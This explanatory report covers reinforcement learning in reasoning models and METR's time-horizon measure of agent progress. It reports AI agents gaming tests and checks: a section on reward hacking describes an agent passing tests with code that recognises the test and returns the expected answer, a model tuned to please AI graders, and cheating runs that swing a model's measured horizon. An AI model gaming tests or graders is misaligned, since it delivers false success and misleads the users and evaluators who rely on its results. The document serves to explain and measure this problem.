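R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although nobody had rewarded length. Longer attempts, in which the model checked its work or tried another approach, were more often correct, so RL reinforced them. These longer attempts use more test-time compute, which is the computing power a model uses while working on a task.

A network does a limited amount of calculation for each token. Writing more tokens allows more calculation and lets the network use earlier results instead of reaching the answer in one step. It can also notice a contradiction and go back. However, the content of the extra text matters. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that an RL-trained model used the word "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, against 0.3 for its base model, and wrote answers twice as long. Inserting such words into the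 base model's answers by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the RL model's own choices.

Developers can also use test-time compute to have a model attempt the same problem repeatedly. When DeepSeek took R1-Zero's most common answer from 16 attempts at each AIME problem, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, but this used roughly 16 times as many tokens.

The last few points on a benchmark can be expensive. Mowshowitz relays results from November 2026 for two OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% on its "high" reasoning setting for about $1,500, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on its maximum setting for about $4,100, though part of that difference comes from the models. The scaffold mattered more than the spending, since Astra scored only 70.3% on the test's standard scaffold and cost $24,200.

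Longer reasoning also makes users wait, fills up the context window, and may not improve answers to easy questions. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 sometimes reasoned far too long about simple problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a much newer model, still recommends maximum effort only for the hardest tasks and moderate effort for everyday agent work. A rise in scores from one model to the next may reflect more reasoning as well as a better model.

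### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

RL may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these effects with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while a large *k* shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

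Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that RL mainly improves reliability. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems in a school mathematics test set, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

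Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that RL's gains can depend on a small number of token choices. RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just starting the base model's answers with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Within 256 attempts, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model alone solved 61.4%, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that RL reduces variety. But a single token can change everything generated after it, so changing 4% of the tokens may change the reasoning substantially.

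The results look different when models use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions that required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. They trained one copy with RL on 200 problems and another to imitate expert solutions to the same problems. With 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions, the base model solved 77, the RL copy 81 and the imitating copy 73. On mathematics without tools, the RL copy and the base model each solved 84 problems.

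The RL copy's lead over the base model could easily be chance, since it gained only five questions and lost one. Its lead over the imitating copy is stronger evidence, because it solved nine questions that the imitating copy couldn't, while the imitating copy solved only one that the RL copy couldn't. Zhu and colleagues add support from four other interactive tests, where RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models at every number of attempts tried.

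Zhu and colleagues also compared single steps and found the RL model no better than the base model. Given the same situation, it chose the better action less than half the time (46.8% on a programming test and 42.8% on FrozenLake). After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better action about two-thirds of the time. Starting from such mistakes, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the base model. RL had mostly improved recovery from errors, which is very valuable on long tasks, as shown in the previous section. The advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agent had few turns to recover.

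The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because enough reliability over many steps is, in practice, a new ability. If a task requires 30 correct choices and RL raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 90%, the success rate rises from about one in a billion attempts to about one in 24. The base model could already get each choice right half the time, but nobody would have seen it finish the task.

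It is unclear how far RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can improve simpler skills until the model can combine them into solutions it couldn't reach before. This answers the usual argument for a limit, which is that a model that never produces a correct solution never earns a reward for one. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still judged that the base model's limits were "largely unbreached".

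Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested the conditions directly by building models from scratch, so they knew all the data the models were trained on. They pretrained the models on arithmetic problems with up to 10 operations. RL did not improve pass@128 on problems of that length. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, produced gains of up to 42%, which extended to problems with up to 20 operations. RL also failed to carry a skill over to a new kind of story problem unless about 1% of the pretraining data had included simple examples of that kind.

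This is the best explanation so far of why the other studies disagree, though a 100-million-parameter model doing arithmetic is far from the frontier. None of the comparisons described here used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. If the pattern holds for large models, RL can keep lengthening the tasks agents complete as long as developers find problems slightly beyond the agents' current ability, but it can't teach a skill that earlier training left out altogether.

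### Why code and mathematics come first

Marking R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts by hand, at 10 minutes each, would have taken over 400 years of full-time work. Software can check a mathematical answer almost instantly and gives the same verdict every time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes part of GRPO's success to its focus on problems with answers that can be checked this way.

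Much other work lacks such a check. Two good editors may disagree about which draft of an article is better, and a company may not know for years whether a change of strategy was wise. By then, many other things will have affected the result, and the company can't repeat the year 15 times to calculate a group mean. Developers can use the opinions of people or another model instead, but this trains the agent to earn a good opinion, which isn't quite the same as doing good work. This may help explain why current systems show weaker judgment on open-ended tasks.

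DeepSeek tested R1 at successive stages of training, and the model's gains closely followed what each stage rewarded. An RL stage aimed at reasoning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, while the score on ArenaHard, a test in which an AI judge marks open-ended answers, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The last stage added rewards based on human preferences, and the ArenaHard score then rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while the AIME score changed by less than two points.

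DeepSeek expects RL to surpass people at any task that a program can evaluate reliably, however hard people find it. Developers can make more work checkable by building simulated offices, shops and databases, though these simulations reward only what their designers thought to check. How quickly developers make more work checkable depends partly on how much more computing power they can give to RL.

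### How training can teach reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In the basket example, an agent could pass the tests without fixing the shop by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The reward would still be 1 and the advantage still +1.73, so GRPO would reinforce this trick just as it reinforced the real repair.

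A model can start doing this without intending to cheat. Over millions of attempts, it will occasionally find a flaw in the scoring by chance. If honest solutions are rare on that task, an attempt that exploits the flaw scores well above most others in its group and gets a large advantage, so the model becomes more likely to use the trick again. Harder tasks can make the problem worse because fewer honest attempts succeed.

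Rewards from another model are especially vulnerable to reward hacking, because the model being trained can learn to produce answers that the scoring model overrates. DeepSeek therefore avoided such rewards for reasoning tasks. It had no reliable alternative for general requests, so it used preference-based rewards for those. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, after finding that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

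Checking a model's method as well as its answer leaves fewer opportunities for reward hacking. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that rewarding correct intermediate steps reduced reward hacking in their arithmetic experiments, where they knew the right steps for every problem. On real agent tasks, the steps are often as hard to judge as the result, and the model can also exploit flaws in how they are scored.

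The problem has persisted in newer models. Mowshowitz judged in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted. He based this on users' reports and his own reading of the tests, which can't show which part of OpenAI's training was responsible. This can also distort measurements of progress, because an agent that has learned to satisfy a grader may exploit weaknesses in the tests that evaluators use to estimate its time horizon.

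## How is a time horizon measured, and how fast has it grown?

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours, more often at shorter tasks and less often at longer ones. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in a paper by Kwa and colleagues. It puts models released years apart on one scale. An ordinary test can't easily do this, because the oldest model scores zero on a test hard enough for the newest.

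The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work on its own. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents often write code in one go where a person would work by trial and error, and they need to look up less. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour.

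### From tasks to scores

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The version it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks from RE-Bench, from a larger collection called HCAST, and from short software tasks that METR wrote for the purpose. Each task is self-contained, and software can score the result. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

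To find out how long the tasks take people, METR then pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which for two people means multiplying their times together and taking the square root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which going from one hour to two counts as much as going from two to four, and it gives a single very slow attempt less influence than the ordinary average would.

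The professionals start each task without having worked with its code before. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. When METR has no reliable human times, which happens most often with the longest tasks, it relies on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the suite that take eight hours or more.

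Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold and tries it on a small set of practice tasks. At this stage, staff choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts each main task six times, because it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs. In theory the runs could finish in a day, but the whole process usually takes at least a week or two.

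Some of that time goes to looking for reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide the scores. They also check that the agent had enough tokens, since an agent that ran out might have succeeded with more. These decisions matter more for the strongest models, whose horizons depend on a few long tasks.

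### The curve and its formula

Each agent now has a set of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. Its formula is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the *h* and *b* that best match the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is one half, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of *h* to *t* matters, so a task half as long as the horizon has the same chance of success whether the horizon is ten minutes or ten hours.

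Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. The curve gives these chances of success:

| Length of task in human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

To find the 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

log₂(*h*/*t*) = ln 4 / *b* = 1.386 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31

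The 80% horizon is therefore 2.31 halvings below four hours, or 240 / 2^2.31 ≈ 48 minutes. A user who can accept one failure in five would have to choose tasks about a fifth as long as the headline figure.

The gap is wider for a model with a flatter curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons on METR's original task suite as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a nearly elevenfold difference that implies a slope of about 0.4. Older models had about the same 80% horizon, so Claude Opus 4.5 set its record mainly by succeeding more often at long tasks, without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

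With a slope of 0.6, the four-hour model's 99% horizon would be just over a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could determine the result. It expects them to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If successive models have the same slope, the 80% and 99% horizons are fixed fractions of the 50% horizon, so all three double at the same rate.

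METR estimates the uncertainty of a horizon by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample from its own tasks and runs, refits the curve, and measures how much the horizon varies. The resulting interval accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the suite, but not for the possibility that the whole suite differs from the work someone wants to predict.

### The horizons since GPT-4

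Most values in the table below are estimates that METR published in January 2026. The approximate values for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's chart in April. Between those dates, on 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following random variation in the data too closely. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

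| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Before or after the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | Before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min | Before |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 min | – | After |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | Before |
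| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | Before |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 h | – | After |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | at least 16 h | – | After |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months. Measurement error can't plausibly account for all of that growth. Even if GPT-4's horizon was at the top of its interval and Claude Opus 4.6's was at the bottom, the increase was more than fortyfold.

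The most recent increases are much less certain. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures for estimating where its curve crosses 50%. The resulting interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent doubling between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months apart, could be real or a statistical accident.

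METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The model had reached the top of the scale, and the test could not show how far beyond it the model might be. Its 80% horizon, which Naam puts at 4 hours, was still well within the range METR could measure. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes excited people on social media taking the result as a sign that AI was "taking off", which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

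The list is also incomplete because METR tests only the models it has time for. It warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A missing model can make progress look slower for a few months and then more sudden.

### From seven months to 89 days

METR's original paper estimated that the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR has not fitted a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of levelling off, and without such a sign the data can't show where the ceiling would be.

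By January 2026, much shorter doubling times were in circulation. METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It had also revised 53 others, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. With the new suite it measured 14 models again and got these doubling times:

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
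|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure barely changed. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both versions use the same estimates for the early years.

Most of the fall in doubling time from 196 days to 89 comes from the choice of starting year. Leaving out everything before 2024 brings the doubling time on the original suite down to 109 days, and the new tasks account for the remaining 20 days. The horizon would grow about 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. That is close to METR's later estimate for models since 2023, but the 2025 paper gave seven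 months.

The new suite made growth look faster because it lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new doubling times lie within the old uncertainty intervals. But those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be if all the tasks were new.

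METR had changed its testing software at the same time, so it checked whether this was responsible. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, which suggests that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons with the old and new software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, for example, was 56 minutes with the old and 57 with the new. The change of tasks therefore matters more than the change of software.

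If the doubling time is shorter for later starting years, growth could be accelerating steadily or could have jumped once to a faster rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, argues for a single jump, from threefold growth a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. The timing of the proposed jump fits the spread of RL on verifiable tasks, which began with o1 in late 2024. But the new suite's trend is based on only 11 record-setting models, and fewer still since 2024, which is too few to distinguish steady acceleration from a single jump.

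### How much depends on the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the successful times alone suggest. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

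If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's time horizon is also twice as long. On a logarithmic chart, this moves every point up by the same distance, so the slope and the doubling time stay the same. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones.

ErnestScribbler names one such error that METR's public data can't rule out: stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and METR's figures would understate both the newest models' horizons and the rate of growth.

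A different error could make growth look faster than it is. The formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Time horizons passed through most of that range in 2024, rising from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about 40 for o1, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 may have come from a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

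The later growth can't have come from the flat stretch, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. An estimate from two models is rough, but this one is much closer to the recent rates than to the original seven-month doubling time.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original suite had taken people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written soon after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, a METR employee thought it no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. The employee also warned that METR might struggle to create similar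 software tasks hard enough to measure the agents of late 2026.

METR published the update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November. It covers publicly available models and focuses on abilities that matter for AI research and development. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding.

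Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure longer horizons, but human times for those tasks are harder to get. Having three people attempt a 100-hour task takes 300 hours of skilled labour, and METR would learn the length of only one task, with less certainty if someone gave up. This is why 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite already had estimated rather than measured times. The more a horizon depends on such estimates, the more their errors affect its level. The growth rate is less affected as long as the estimates are wrong by a similar factor at every task length. If people underestimate a month's work by a larger factor than a day's, the newest models' horizons will be too low.

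A new suite can also change the trend by itself. The January suite shortened the doubling time since 2024 by about a fifth. Joining the November horizons directly to the older ones would mix progress by the models with changes in the tasks. Testing the same models on both suites separates the two, and METR did this for 14 models in January. Old models are hard to compare this way because companies withdraw them, and because the models may do so badly on very long tasks that the results provide little information about their abilities.

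### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ widely in length. Across all economically valuable work, it expects some to be thousands of times longer than others. Horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, which is a lag of about two years if both double every 131 days.

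*WeirdML Time Horizons* provides a comparison from outside METR. It applies the idea to WeirdML, a test made of unusual machine-learning problems, on which models work without external tools. Here is how the two scales compare for four models:

| Model | METR's tasks | WeirdML | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 min | 24 min | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 14.5 h | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 6 h | 30.6 h | 5 |
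| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 37.7 h | 3 |

For these four, the horizons on the two tests differ by a factor of three to seven, although both tests consist largely of programming. The growth rates are much closer. The WeirdML horizon doubled every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8), while METR's figure for models since 2023 is equivalent to a doubling every 4.3 months (interval 3.5 to 5.3).

Results on WeirdML don't support the idea that growth sped up everywhere in 2024. On METR's tasks, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. On WeirdML, it doubled about every four months up to o1-preview, an early version of o1 released in September 2024, and every six and a half months after that. The early WeirdML estimates are very uncertain (GPT-4's interval runs from 4 to 51 minutes), so a constant rate would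 also fit.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reached a similar result with other methods in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent RL training has not focused on work without tools, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, which makes any change of pace hard to detect. It also warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way where answers are harder to check.

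Time horizons also vary widely within software. The METR employee's essay describes agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a huge game to another system. Such jobs would take people weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. The agents did them imperfectly, but better than most people expected. All of these jobs had very precise specifications, as the Bun port did. By contrast, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks inside AI companies only when the tasks take people about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. If he is right that the gap is widening, AI research is an exception to the shared growth rate.

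## What do time-horizon figures leave out?

Some of the most detailed criticism of time horizons comes from inside METR. In January 2026, a main author on METR's original paper wrote that many people overstate how precise the figures are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Many of the known flaws make the estimated horizons too long or too short without changing how fast they grow. A few could also affect the growth rate, and the choice of tasks limits what either the horizons or their growth rate can predict.

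### Equal multiples are not equal gains

On METR's chart, a rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. The two rises are equal gains in ability only if each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested whether this is true, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

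They used item-response theory, a method for analysing exams. An examiner can work out how hard each question is and how able each student is just from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question that only the best students get right must be hard, and a student who gets the hard questions right must be able. In this case the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. If model *j* has ability *αⱼ* and task *i* has difficulty *θᵢ*, the model's chance of success *p* satisfies:

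ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *αⱼ* − *βθᵢ*

The number *β* is the same for every model and sets how strongly difficulty affects the chance of success. That chance is 50% when *αⱼ* equals *βθᵢ*.

The next step is to relate difficulty to human time. METR uses a straight line, with time on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can bend to fit the data. They let it rise or stay flat but not fall. The curve was nearly straight except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

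Where tasks get only a little harder as they get longer, a small gain in ability extends the time horizon a lot. A model that completes half of all 3-minute tasks needs to improve only slightly to complete half of all 30-minute tasks, but it then needs to improve much more to complete half of all 5-hour tasks.

A flexible curve can fit random variation, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by hiding about a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the hidden results from the rest. It was more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the improvement came from six models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

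*BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a different item-response model to METR's data and found that a straight line accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. A line can fit the whole range well and still miss one flat stretch, so this result is compatible with the spline.

In March, METR had fitted a separate spline to each model, but these did not predict unseen results better than its simpler curves. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline worked because all the models shared it. They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' abilities directly, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points almost matched METR's published horizons. So the chart seems to be a good record of ability at these tasks, even though its labels in minutes are partly wrong.

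The labels matter more for forecasts. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond that. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a small gain in ability could greatly lengthen horizons. Horizons could also stall while models keep improving, if week-long tasks turn out to be much harder.

### Whose time is it?

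METR's figures for how long tasks take people contain a lot of random error. METR (2026) estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that about 80% of expert guesses, which it uses when it has no other estimate, fall within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

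Random errors in the recorded task times probably make the strongest models' horizons too long. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include more overestimates than underestimates, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. The strongest models' horizons depend heavily on those tasks.

To estimate how much noise in the human times inflates time horizons, METR added more noise, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the noise also makes recent growth look faster. With the lower figure, the doubling time between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 would be about four months instead of three and a half. METR considers the correction very uncertain, but it is small compared with the eighteenfold growth between those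 two models.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. The contractors also start without knowing the code, which alone can make them much slower.

Suppose a payment program sometimes charges customers twice. An engineer who has maintained it for years suspects the right file at once and fixes it in 20 minutes. A contractor spends an hour and 40 minutes learning how the program handles payments, then makes the same 20-minute fix. If METR timed the contractor, it would record a two-hour task, but an agent that did the job would save the company only 20 minutes of its own engineer's time.

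METR says its figures probably overestimate how long the tasks would take an expert in their daily work, because the contractors used for comparison lack that expert's background knowledge. METR argues that the comparison is fair because agents start without the background too. But the time horizon then overstates how much of the work done by a company's existing staff an agent could replace.

### Reliability

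Marcus objects that a chart based on only a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with current AI. METR accepts that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean people should hand over every two-hour task to an agent. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to detect.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to stricter standards. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon *h* is its half-life. For a task of length *t*:

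*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The agent succeeds at half of the tasks of length *h*, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. To find the 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32*h*

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original task suite. From that, Ord's formula, which assumes a constant risk of failure throughout a task, predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The model failed more often on short tasks, and succeeded more often on long ones, than the formula predicts.

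Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that lets the risk change during a task:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The risk of failure is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is lower. Hamilton found a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents, with little change from older models to newer ones. At that value, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Ord was puzzled that this model had an ordinary *k*, since a lower one would have explained the gap. He thinks noise in the data may be responsible.

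The risk of failure may fall as an agent works partly because the agent can do some tasks of a given length and not others, as GPT-5's results suggested. If so, an agent that is still on course after an hour is probably working on a task it can do. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's models. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in only about 60%. A 50% horizon is therefore more useful to someone who has learned which tasks an agent can do.

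Part of the mismatch for Claude Opus 4.5 also comes from how METR fits its curves. The formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so even a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR showed this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also made every curve too flat, including the one behind Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes.

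METR derives both its 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figures don't independently confirm the 50% ones. Using other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of curve matters less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both METR's formula and a constant-risk one like Ord's to a set of mathematical puzzles, and found much the same ranking of models with each.

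The 99% time horizon depends heavily on which curve is used to estimate it. Hamilton's formula and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. METR estimates that measuring this horizon directly would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than it now has in total.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues, by contrast, that holding models to a fixed success rate understates their progress toward human ability. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an agent could match them on very long tasks while completing far fewer than half of them. This is a fair point about comparing models with people, but METR's data are a poor source for the human success rate because its contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

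### Cheating and influential tasks

When evaluators find reward hacking in a test run, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators leave those runs out, and 70% if it counts as success. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, those rates correspond to time horizons of about 7.5, 20 and 53 hours.

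METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

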